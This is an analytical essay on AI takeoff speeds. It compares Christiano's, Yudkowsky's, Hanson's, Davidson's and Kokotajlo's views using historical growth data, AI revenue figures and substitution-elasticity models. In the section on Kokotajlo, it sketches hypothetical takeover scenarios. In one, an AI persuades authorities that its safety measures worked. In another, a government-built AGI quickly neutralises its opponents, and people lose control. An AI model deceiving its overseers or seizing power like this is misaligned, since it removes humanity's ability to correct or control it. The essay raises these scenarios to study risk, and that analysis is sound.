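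Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was the evolution of humans. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact, so he inferred that some small changes in design must bring very large gains in general ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* estimates what a similar pace would mean for AI. The step from chimpanzees to humans took about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian, and the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so going from that level to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff, though the post calls the comparison very forced.

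Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent technology, so it could leave easy improvements in those abilities unused for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, and would adopt such improvements as soon as they found them. This seems a good reason to give the precedent less weight, as Astral Codex Ten also concluded. It doesn't rule out a jump, because companies can only use improvements they know about.

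They disagreed in a similar way about AI that improves AI. Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, and he saw no reason why this would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. He thought AI should at some point double the pace of progress across the whole field, and that the pace might double again in another six months, then again in three. But he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds.

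By late 2026, each side had some evidence. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. That closely resembles the intermediate stage Christiano described, although it covers one company and not the whole field. Official projections of world growth, however, are still close to 3%, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Those projections don't refute Christiano, whose prediction concerns only the order of two events that haven't happened. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

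### The ratio between successive doubling times

Christiano's definition is one case of a more general measure, the ratio between each doubling time and the next. In Davidson's example, output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, which gives ratios of 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less a slow one. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that the ratios would be about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, and put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

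Small differences in the ratio matter a lot. If the current doubling takes D years and each later one is shorter by a factor of r, all the later doublings together take

D ÷ r + D ÷ r<sup>2</sup> + D ÷ r<sup>3</sup> + … = D ÷ (r − 1)

If D is 23 years, the formula gives 23 years for a ratio of 2, under 8 years for a ratio of 4 and just over 3 years for a ratio of 8. Infinitely many doublings would fit into that time, as in Ord's theorem about research cycles. Output can't become infinite, so no ratio above 1 can last forever. The formula is therefore useful only for the early doublings.

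Davidson calculated the historical ratios from estimates of world output that the researcher David Roodman had assembled:

| Year | Doubling time (years) | Equivalent yearly growth | Ratio of previous doubling time to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1,055 | 0.07% | 0.5 |
| 1500 | 539 | 0.13% | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 223 | 0.3% | 2.4 |
| 1870 | 83 | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| 1913 | 33 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 31 | 2.3% | 1.1 |
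| 1962 | 26 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 23 | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 19 | 3.7% | 1.2 |

The ratios were between 2 and 3 for the four doublings from 1100 to 1913 and have been below 2 since. The doubling time fell about sixteenfold between 1500 and 1913, but no ratio reached 3, so even the Industrial Revolution was not a fast takeoff on this scale. Growth hasn't sped up since 1977, so a slow takeoff would also break from the recent trend.

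AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for faster takeoffs in the past. For each date in a series of world output estimates, the research group checked how long output had taken to double. It then checked whether output had already completed a doubling in at most four times as many years before that. There were two apparent exceptions:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
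- It doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

The second exception covers the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, and depends on very few data points. In the 15,000 years before that period, output grew by only about a third of what a doubling needed, so at that pace a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. The growth after AD 1300 almost qualifies as another exception, because output doubled in 300 years without having doubled in the previous 1,200. It doesn't qualify because an earlier 1,200-year period, ending in 1200, did contain a doubling. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth may also have been recovery.

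The ancient figures are weak evidence. Nobody measured output in 5000 BC, so economic historians mostly infer it from rough population estimates. When the estimates are thousands of years apart, a sudden acceleration and a gradual one can look the same. The exceptions make it hard to argue that a fast takeoff would be unprecedented, but the better data from recent centuries contain no example of one.

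Estimates that cover a longer period give lower ratios. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that when the world economy doubles in size, the amount it adds each year rises by a factor of 2<sup>1.5</sup> to 2<sup>1.75</sup>, so its percentage growth rate rises by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. The typical ratio between successive doubling times is the same. In this description, the record is one continuous acceleration with many interruptions.

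### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson interprets the same record as a few long periods of steady growth separated by rapid transitions. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three modes of growth: foraging, farming and industry. His 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives rounded figures.

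| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson draws two separate forecasts from this record. One is a forecast of steepness. If the next transition speeds up growth by as much as the last two did, 60 to 250 times, the article predicts that output will double every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives three weeks to three months. The shorter figures fit a starting point of about six years, which is the doubling time that Hanson's preferred model gives for industry once it fully dominates.)

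The other is a forecast of the start date. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, industry has already exceeded that number and the next transition is overdue. Hanson also considered the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, which went through about 16 doublings. By that comparison, the next transition would come around 2075.

The two forecasts can fail independently. A new mode might arrive on time but only triple the growth rate, or arrive centuries late and be as fast as Hanson predicts. Neither forecast has been stable from one version of the work to the next:

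| Version | Start of the next mode | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | within about 50 years | one month to four years |
| May 2000, preferred model | 1976 or 1996 from the human modes, 2072 from brain growth | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| 2008 article | overdue, or about 2075 | a week to a month |

The 1998 figures come from an abstract on Hanson's page *The Economics of Science Fiction*. The 2000 version counts doublings differently, which moves the dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120. The abstract of the final version says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days.

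The evidence for these estimates is weak because there have been only two transitions between human modes. They provide two examples of how much growth speeds up, and the two completed modes provide two examples of how long a mode lasts. The brain-growth era adds one more of each, but it isn't obvious that brain size and economic output belong in the same series. The agreement between the estimates of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks also depends on the choice of curve. Hanson's alternative model, a sum of four exponentials, fits the data almost as well as the preferred one, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it gives doubling times for the next mode of anywhere from 18 days to four years.

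Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The alternative predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the new doubling time was almost exactly the same as with the full data, so Hanson concluded that the forecasts of growth rates were more reliable than the forecasts of dates.

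Since then, however, output has grown more slowly than the preferred model predicted. The model had industry halfway through taking over from farming in 2020, and gave industry a doubling time of 6.3 years. At the halfway point, the model's growth rate is the average of the farming and industry rates, so output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years. Davidson's figure for 2019 is 19 years.

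It isn't clear that growth has had separate modes. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth has plainly been much faster since the Industrial Revolution, but that either continuous acceleration or a new mode could explain this. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foraging and early farming "pretty poor" and suggests testing his model against archaeological evidence. The model predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, without a separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites finds of early stone-tipped spears and an early settlement in Jordan as support. These finds count against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, but they fit continuous acceleration as well as they fit his model.

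Hanson's later post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* proposes a cause for the next transition that doesn't depend on counting past growth modes. Factories can double the stock of physical equipment in weeks or months, but the supply of human workers grows slowly. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the whole economy might double every month or so. Machines about as capable as people would be enough for this, without an intelligence explosion. This argument is a stronger reason to take very fast growth seriously than the pattern of past doublings, but it depends on machines replacing nearly all human work.

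### Kokotajlo's case against measuring output

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argues that growth is the wrong thing to watch. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, matters most. It could come years before an AI openly takes over, and also before growth speeds up.

Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms to speed up the world economy, whereas an AI might make AI's rise irreversible just by persuading the authorities that its safety measures had worked. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still advise a political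 faction. Governments might also keep the best AI to themselves, in which case it would change the balance of power but add little to output.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism to show that power can shift long before growth speeds up. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this, but world growth didn't pick up noticeably until around 1850. He warns against relying on this analogy, since conquest by people with better ships differs from losing control of AI in many ways.

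He also describes two futures in which Christiano's test is misleading about what matters. In one, profitable AI products, small accidents and visible research progress give people years of warning, but companies take so long to put the products to use that growth jumps from 3% to 300%. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, although people had time to prepare. In the other, a government gathers enormous computing power and quickly builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though people lost control almost immediately.

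Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slower if the period before the point of no return includes smaller failures to learn from, varied AI systems, widespread alarm, several leading projects and a world that is already changing fast. These conditions are closer to what a government needs to know, but they are hard to measure and needn't occur together, so two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether takeoff was slow.

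The best reply is that output can be observed and is correlated with much of what Kokotajlo cares about. Davidson uses it because it tracks military power, technological progress and civilisation's total productive capacity. He expects growth to stay steady or slow without advanced AI, barring a few other possible breakthroughs such as radical biotechnology. If growth rose well above 5% with no other obvious cause, it would be reasonable to attribute the rise to AI. A benchmark score can't show how much AI has changed the world in the way that output growth can.

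But growth is least correlated with power in the cases that worry Kokotajlo most, where a few people or systems gain power without producing much for sale. Davidson grants that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous abilities do, so he puts more emphasis on measures of AI capability. A surge in growth would be good evidence that an impact takeoff had begun, but growth could still be normal when people have little time left.

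In a later review of his post, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to rise before the point of no return. Christiano thought AI would greatly shorten product development, so companies could put each system to work in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Output will follow capability closely enough to give some warning if companies can deploy systems that quickly, but otherwise the warning may come too late.

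## Measuring the share of the economy involved

World output can grow at its usual 3% or so a year while a small part of the economy grows many times faster. The growth rate alone therefore doesn't tell a forecaster how much of the economy is taking part in a takeoff. "Share of the economy" can mean any of four fractions:

- the share of paid work that AI could do
- the share of work that AI actually does
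- spending on AI, or revenue from it, divided by world output
- the share of world output that is growing faster because of AI.

Suppose AI could do half of all paid work, and employers use it for a fifth of that work. AI then does 10% of all paid work. If AI companies charge a twentieth of what people charged, they take in only 0.5% of what employers used to spend on labour. Growth may have sped up only in a few industries that reorganised around AI and together produce 3% of output. The share of this economy that involves AI is therefore 50%, 10%, 3% or 0.5%, depending on the measure.

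### Work that AI could do and work that it does

Davidson's main measure of takeoff, from 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, concerns work that AI could do. The *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by pay in 2020:

weight of a task = pay that people earn while doing it ÷ pay that people earn for all tasks

Each person's pay for a task is the time they spend on it multiplied by their hourly pay. Say a lawyer earns $100 an hour and a clerk earns $20, and both work 40 hours a week. The lawyer spends 10 of those hours drafting documents and the clerk spends 20. Together they earn $4,800 a week, $1,400 of it for drafting, so drafting has a weight of 29%. This is lower than drafting's 37.5% share of their time because the lower-paid clerk does most of it.

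Davidson divides jobs into the smallest possible subtasks, so that AI either can or can't do each one. Unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, has no weight.

The measure excludes the cost of running the AI, because Davidson thought computing power was already cheap enough. When he wrote the report, a chip that did about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second rented for $1 an hour. A common estimate for the human brain is 10<sup>15</sup>, so ten chips would match a brain for about $10 an hour. He therefore expected AI to be cheaper than people at any task it could do. He acknowledged that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and that the first AI able to do a task might be expensive.

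The number of AI copies still matters, because fully automating a task requires enough chips to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can fully automate email only when it can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day.

Davidson described quantities like this as "mostly not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today". Benchmarks test AI on narrow sets of tasks, and someone would have to judge how far each result carries over to the thousands of tasks in real jobs.

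The work AI actually does is easier to observe, at least inside one organisation. For example, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, but this work is a tiny and unusual part of the economy.

Even with perfect records, a forecaster would have to choose between measuring AI's share of all the work now done and its share of the work people used to do. Suppose people used to translate 1,000 pages a day. Now they translate 900, and AI translates 9,100, mostly pages nobody would have paid a person to translate. AI does 91% of the translation but has taken over only 10% of the work people used to do. The 10% is the better guide to jobs, but the 91% better reflects how much the world would lose if the AI stopped working.

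### What the world spends on AI

AI developers' revenue is easier to measure. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Together, the two largest developers had annualised revenue of about $131 billion.

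Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's revenue would be about $70 billion, which would raise the total to $151 billion without anyone buying more AI.

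Annualised figures also exceed actual sales when a company is growing quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, less than the annualised $81 billion the company reported a month after the quarter ended.

In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) cite an estimate that revenue from all generative AI was approaching $200 billion a year in August. They call this around one-thousandth of the world economy, which is a little low. If world output is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, the share is about 0.17%.

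Other counts cover much less or much more. In July, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast what users would spend on AI models and platforms during 2026. Gartner's (2026) May forecast covered all AI spending, including chips, servers and devices. Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) gives the capital spending that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet had planned for the year as of late April, much of it for AI.

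| What the count covers | Amount | Share of $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| AI models and platforms, 2026 (Gartner) | $64 billion | 0.05% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, annualised, late 2026 | $131 billion | 0.11% |
| Generative AI, annualised, August 2026 (You and Bye) | almost $200 billion | 0.17% |
| Capital spending by four cloud companies, 2026 (Yahoo Finance) | $725 billion | 0.6% |
| All AI spending, 2026 (Gartner) | $2.59 trillion | 2.2% |

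The largest count is 40 times the smallest, and both come from Gartner. The smallest is below the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because it covers a calendar year. The two companies started 2026 at a combined annualized $30 billion, so their revenue over the whole year will be well under $131 billion. Gartner may also define the market more narrowly.

The $2.59 trillion, by contrast, can count the same server several times. A cloud company buys the server and rents it to an AI developer, which sells a subscription to a law firm, and the price at each step can include the server's cost. World output counts only the value that each company adds, so the true share is probably well below 2.2%.

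Revenue also leaves out Anthropic's internal use of Claude for research, which may be the most important use for a takeoff. It excludes the value people get from free chatbots and the value paying customers get beyond what they pay.

Investment reflects what companies expect from AI more than what AI does now. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. The total is eleven times its annualised revenue, so the company is betting on a much larger share of the economy than it has today.

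### The part of the economy that has sped up

World output is the output of the AI sector plus the output of everything else. If the AI sector grows from A to A + ΔA while the rest grows from R to R + ΔR, total growth is (ΔA + ΔR) ÷ (A + R). Splitting this into two terms gives

total growth = AI's share × AI's growth + the rest's share × the rest's growth

where the shares are those at the start of the period. A sector that triples grows by 200%, so if it starts with 0.1% of output, it adds only 0.2 percentage points to world growth in its first year. The table continues this example, with the rest of the economy growing at 3% a year.

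| Years from the start | AI's share of output | World growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 16% |
| 5 | 17% | 37% |
| 6 | 38% | 78% |

An AI sector that starts at 0.1% of the economy and triples every year would match the rest of the economy in 6.3 years if the rest doesn't grow, or 6.5 years if it grows at 3% a year. Starting at 0.17% shortens this by about six months. For the first two years, an economist who looked only at world growth could easily miss the AI sector. World growth reaches 5% a year when AI's share is about 1%, and 20% when its share is about 9%. Davidson's takeoff, from 5% to 20% growth, would therefore take roughly two years and end with AI still a small part of the economy.

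A similar calculation by You and Bye gives about six years. They use it to show that AI revenue will either stop tripling within that time or dramatically reshape the economy. They call the calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast.

By the same formula, total growth can rise by the same amount whether growth speeds up across the whole economy or in only a small part of it. If world growth rose from 3.1% to 4%, the whole economy might be growing 0.9 percentage points faster, or 1% of it might be growing at 93% while the other 99% still grew at 3.1%. Telling these apart requires figures for separate industries and countries.

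Those figures show a narrow effect so far. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes world growth as steady but uneven, with demand for AI lifting countries in the technology supply chain. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) found that US technology spending stayed strong in late 2025 but that its high import content offset its effect on American output. When an American company buys a chip from Taiwan, the chip adds to Taiwan's output rather than America's. So in late 2026 the visible speed-up is in the industries that build AI and their suppliers, rather than in the industries that use it.

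Whether AI revenue will keep tripling is uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold to $105 billion by August 2026. About three months later, in late 2026, it was $131 billion. That is 25% higher, equivalent to growing 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI's revenue was flat for the last two of those months despite the release of new flagship models in mid-November, though a billing mistake gave most users too large a discount on them. Three months is too short to establish a slowdown, especially with figures from different dates, but the data don't support a forecast of faster growth.

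You and Bye suggest that the revenue surge in early 2026 may have been temporary, caused by coding agents becoming good enough to use widely. Revenue had grown more than tenfold after ChatGPT's launch, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. If each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption, revenue can keep growing quickly for as long as AI keeps improving. If adoption is one long wave, growth will slow as the market fills up, even with better models.

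### When smooth growth counts as a fast takeoff

AI's growth rate also determines how large its share will be when the world economy takes off. Suppose AI output simply adds to human output, as it would if AI could replace people in any job. Hold human output at 1, and let AI output start at a and grow k-fold a year. Over one year the total goes from 1 + a to 1 + ka, so it doubles when

1 + ka = 2(1 + a), which gives a = 1 ÷ (k − 2)

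The first one-year doubling therefore begins when AI output is 1/(k − 2) of human output. If k is 2 or less, it never begins, because the total can't grow faster than its fastest-growing part. Four years earlier, AI output was smaller by a factor of k<sup>4</sup>, so over those four years the total has grown by a factor of

(1 + a) ÷ (1 + a/k<sup>4</sup>)

Takeoff is slow by Christiano's test if this factor is at least 2, because output then doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year.

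| Yearly growth of AI output (k) | AI's share one year before the one-year doubling begins | AI's share when it begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 44% | 67% | 2.85-fold | slow |
| 3-fold | 25% | 50% | 1.98-fold | just fast |
| 4-fold | 11% | 33% | 1.50-fold | fast |
| 10-fold | 1.2% | 11% | 1.12-fold | fast |

AI grows smoothly in every row. But when it grows tenfold a year, it makes up barely 1% of the economy one year before the economy starts to double annually, so total output looks almost flat until shortly before then.

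Christiano gave the threefold case in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. He pointed out that human output would also be growing, which makes the takeoff slow in that case. If human output grows at 3% a year, the boundary rises from just under 3 to about 3.2.

At the time, he thought AI output was growing more than threefold a year. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but nearly all of that probability was for scenarios close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to the abrupt jump people usually mean by "fast takeoff".

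He also thought the real economy would probably have a slower takeoff than the sum implies. People and AI working together should produce more than the two would separately, which makes AI valuable earlier. In one version of this, AI handles short tasks while people handle long ones, and he put perhaps a 30% chance on this alone making takeoff clearly slow. The supply of computers and other equipment would also grow more slowly than AI labour, and investment in AI can't keep rising at its recent pace.

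Christiano's main reason for expecting a faster takeoff was that AI might work mostly on AI research. Only a small minority of people do that work, so AI could speed it up noticeably once it matched millions of workers instead of billions. The measured speed of takeoff would then depend on how accountants value AI research. It might be a large share of output before takeoff if they value it at what researchers earn, but a small share if they value it like any other mental work. Christiano expected some reasonable measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one.

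AI revenue growth has been both above and below the boundary. Estimates by You and Bye put it at 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual pace of 7.5-fold in early to mid-2026, and the figures since August imply 2.4-fold. These rates don't settle the matter, because the test depends on how fast AI grows when it is a quarter or a third of the economy, a few hundred times its present share.

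### Slow takeoff in dollars

Christiano has also restated slow takeoff as one in which general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so that full automation of the economy looks like the next step in an existing trend. In a fast takeoff, they earn much less beforehand. He thought revenue that high would make a slow takeoff by the original test very likely. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow by that test would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

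The two versions are closely related. With human output at $120 trillion, the table above implies AI output of $40 trillion a year before the one-year doubling begins if k is 3, but only $1.5 trillion if k is 10.

The revenue version gives evidence sooner, because AI revenue can grow a thousandfold before it affects world growth. Christiano suggested that the cost of running AI might be a steadier measure, because revenue changes when a company starts doing in-house what it used to buy.

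He argued that AI revenue is already evidence for slow takeoff. Suppose someone who believes in fast takeoff expects it to begin when AI revenue is between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with equal probability for each factor of ten. At $200 billion, revenue has passed 4.3 of the six factors of ten in that range, so this person would have expected a 72% chance of takeoff starting before this point. Someone who believes in slow takeoff would have expected revenue to get this far, so the odds of slow takeoff rise by a factor of 3.5. A person who started at even odds would now give slow takeoff a 78% chance.

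Critics answered that a fast takeoff does not imply this. They argued that if AGI will need a different kind of AI from today's language models, language model revenue is no more relevant to takeoff than revenue from any other software. They added that nobody should have expected AI revenue to stop short of $1 billion, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year and crude machine translation had been free online since the 1990s.

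Christiano replied that if AI of today's kind transforms the world before AGI exists, that is a slow takeoff. So anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must think revenue from today's kind of AI will stop growing at some level, and should be able to say roughly what that level is.

This seems right, but the evidence is much weaker than a factor of 3.5 if the critics' starting point is reasonable. Someone who always expected revenue to stop between $100 billion and $10 trillion has had only 15% of that range ruled out, which raises the odds of a slow takeoff by a factor of about 1.2. Revenue will provide much stronger evidence about the disagreement as it goes from $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

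Generative AI revenue may not reach the revenue test's threshold before superintelligence arrives. If revenue tripled every year from August 2026, it would be about $2.6 trillion at the end of 2028, when Ruth expects superintelligence. Her forecast would then count as a fast takeoff by this test simply because her dates are early.

### How falling prices distort shares

Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so a task's share of spending can fall even as people use much more of it. Suppose the world spends 1% of its output on transcribing speech. AI then takes over the whole task and makes it a thousand times cheaper, and people use a hundred times as much of it. Spending on transcription falls to a tenth of what it was, or about 0.1% of output.

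AI's share of spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than prices fall, so revenue can understate the growth of AI's work. If revenue triples in a year when the price of a given piece of work halves, AI is doing six times as much work. Revenue would place that economy close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, although the growth in work places it well within fast takeoff.

Falling prices also affect measured world output, because statisticians use prices to convert spending into real output. *Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff may be too narrow* gives an example in which AI makes half of the goods in a standard basket far cheaper while the other half hardly changes in price. If each half starts at $50, a tenfold price cut to the first half lowers the cost of the basket from $100 to $55, and a 10,000-fold cut lowers it to just over $50. The same income then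 buys about 1.8 times as many baskets after the tenfold cut and about 2 times as many after the 10,000-fold cut. Measured output differs little between the two cases, although the world with the 10,000-fold cut would probably be much stranger.

The example assumes that people buy the two halves in fixed proportions. If they kept spending half their money on the cheap goods, and statisticians updated the weights continuously, measured output would rise about 3-fold in one case and 100-fold in the other. Large price falls therefore disappear from the growth figures mainly when people soon have as much of the cheap product as they want. That may well happen with transcription, but it is less likely with scientific research, where people could keep finding new uses for cheaper work.

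Davidson's fixed weights avoid the problem for the share of work that AI could do. Transcription keeps its 2020 weight however cheap it becomes, so automating it always counts the same. But the weights go out of date. Hardly anyone earned a living in 2020 by directing teams of AI agents, so that work has almost no weight in the measure, however many people do it now. AI might be able to do 90% of the 2020 tasks while a growing number of people earn their pay from tasks the measure leaves out.

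## Why automating part of the economy may limit growth

In the transcription example, the price fell by a factor of 1,000, but people used only 100 times as much. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how readily people replace one thing with another as the other becomes relatively cheaper. If A's price falls by 1% compared with B's, people use about σ% more of A for each unit of B. The elasticity in the transcription example is two-thirds, because 1,000<sup>2/3</sup> is 100.

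When σ is 0, people need two goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When it is very high, as with two brands of petrol, a small price cut can win nearly all the buyers. When a good gets cheaper, people spend more on it if σ is above 1 and less if σ is below 1. When σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of one good can't make up for a shortage of everything else.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite computers as evidence that σ is below 1 for the tasks that make up an economy. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. They set σ at 0.3, partly because most estimates of σ between machines and workers lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ for individual tasks should be lower.

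### The ceiling on output

Jones and Tonetti combine the output of many tasks with this formula:

Y = (α<sub>1</sub>Y<sub>1</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + α<sub>2</sub>Y<sub>2</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + …)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Y is total output, Y<sub>1</sub> is the output of the first task, and α<sub>1</sub> is that task's weight. The formula is easiest to follow when σ is one half. Suppose AI multiplies the output of some tasks by a, those tasks account for a share s of today's spending, and nothing else changes. If today's total output is 1, the new total satisfies

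1 ÷ Y = s ÷ a + (1 − s)

Similarly, someone who covers half of a journey's distance instantly only doubles their average speed, because the other half takes as long as before. If s is 50%, a tenfold gain on the AI tasks raises total output 1.82 times, and a thousandfold gain raises it 1.998 times. As a grows without limit, s ÷ a approaches zero and output approaches 1 ÷ (1 − s) times its original level. This limit is 2% more output if s is 2%, twice as much if s is 50%, and four times as much if s is 75%.

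For other values of σ below 1, the limit is (1 ÷ (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>. The table gives this limit as a multiple of today's output.

| Share of spending on the tasks AI takes over | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.41 | 1.81 | 4 | 64 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

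Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would raise output by at most 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is one half. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output. With their σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in cognitive work would raise total output by only 19% (they write 18%). Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones in which cognitive labour is half of all inputs. The gain is again 19%, which fits a σ of 0.2.

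The share of tasks that AI automates therefore limits the economic effect of even a vertical rise in capability. Suppose Ruth is right that superintelligence arrives at the end of 2028, every company adopts it overnight, and it does half of the economy's tasks infinitely well. With σ at one half, output still can't quite double. Christiano's one-year doubling would also require some improvement in the other half of the tasks. The gain from automation happens only once, and afterwards output grows only as fast as the remaining tasks improve.

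### What could raise the ceiling

The calculation assumes that people whose work AI takes over don't move to other tasks. Suppose instead that people do all the work today, AI takes over half of it, and everyone displaced moves to the other half and is equally good at it. Output of the remaining tasks then doubles, so with σ at one half the ceiling rises from two to four times today's output. The general limit becomes (1 ÷ (1 − s))<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>, the formula Tadepalli uses for AI research. The true limit probably lies between these two cases, since a displaced accountant can't immediately work as an electrician, and wiring more houses takes more cable as well as more electricians.

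Davidson's 2023 model has a limit of this kind. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if physical capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and the level of technology stay fixed, because thinking cannot replace physical things such as bricks. The earlier formula gives a limit of exactly fourfold if cognitive labour accounts for half of output and σ is two-thirds. With those values, ten times as much cognitive labour multiplies output by 2.3, a hundred times as much by 3.3, and a thousand times as much by 3.8.

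A fourfold increase is still large. If the world reached it in two years, output would double twice, which is far more than Christiano's test requires. Technology would not stay fixed for long if billions of AI researchers were working on it, so the limit applies mainly to the period before new inventions and factories arrive.

### Hard-to-improve sectors and weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019; first circulated in 2017) treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began with looms and steam engines. In the version of its model where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, machines gradually take over tasks from people at a pace the modeller chooses. Neither machines nor people get better at any particular task, so growth comes from machines taking over more tasks.

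The main result is a form of Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slowly improving sectors to absorb a growing share of spending. In the example with σ at one half, a tenfold gain on half the tasks cuts their share of spending from 50% to 9%, so further gains on those tasks add little to growth. Essential sectors that are hard to improve can therefore hold growth down even if AI also generates ideas. Growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, so the outcome depends on whether some essential task always needs people.

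Jones and Tonetti, who call such tasks "weak links", model an economy in which machines and people both improve at each task, and companies automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The two cost the same at that point, so switching itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people.

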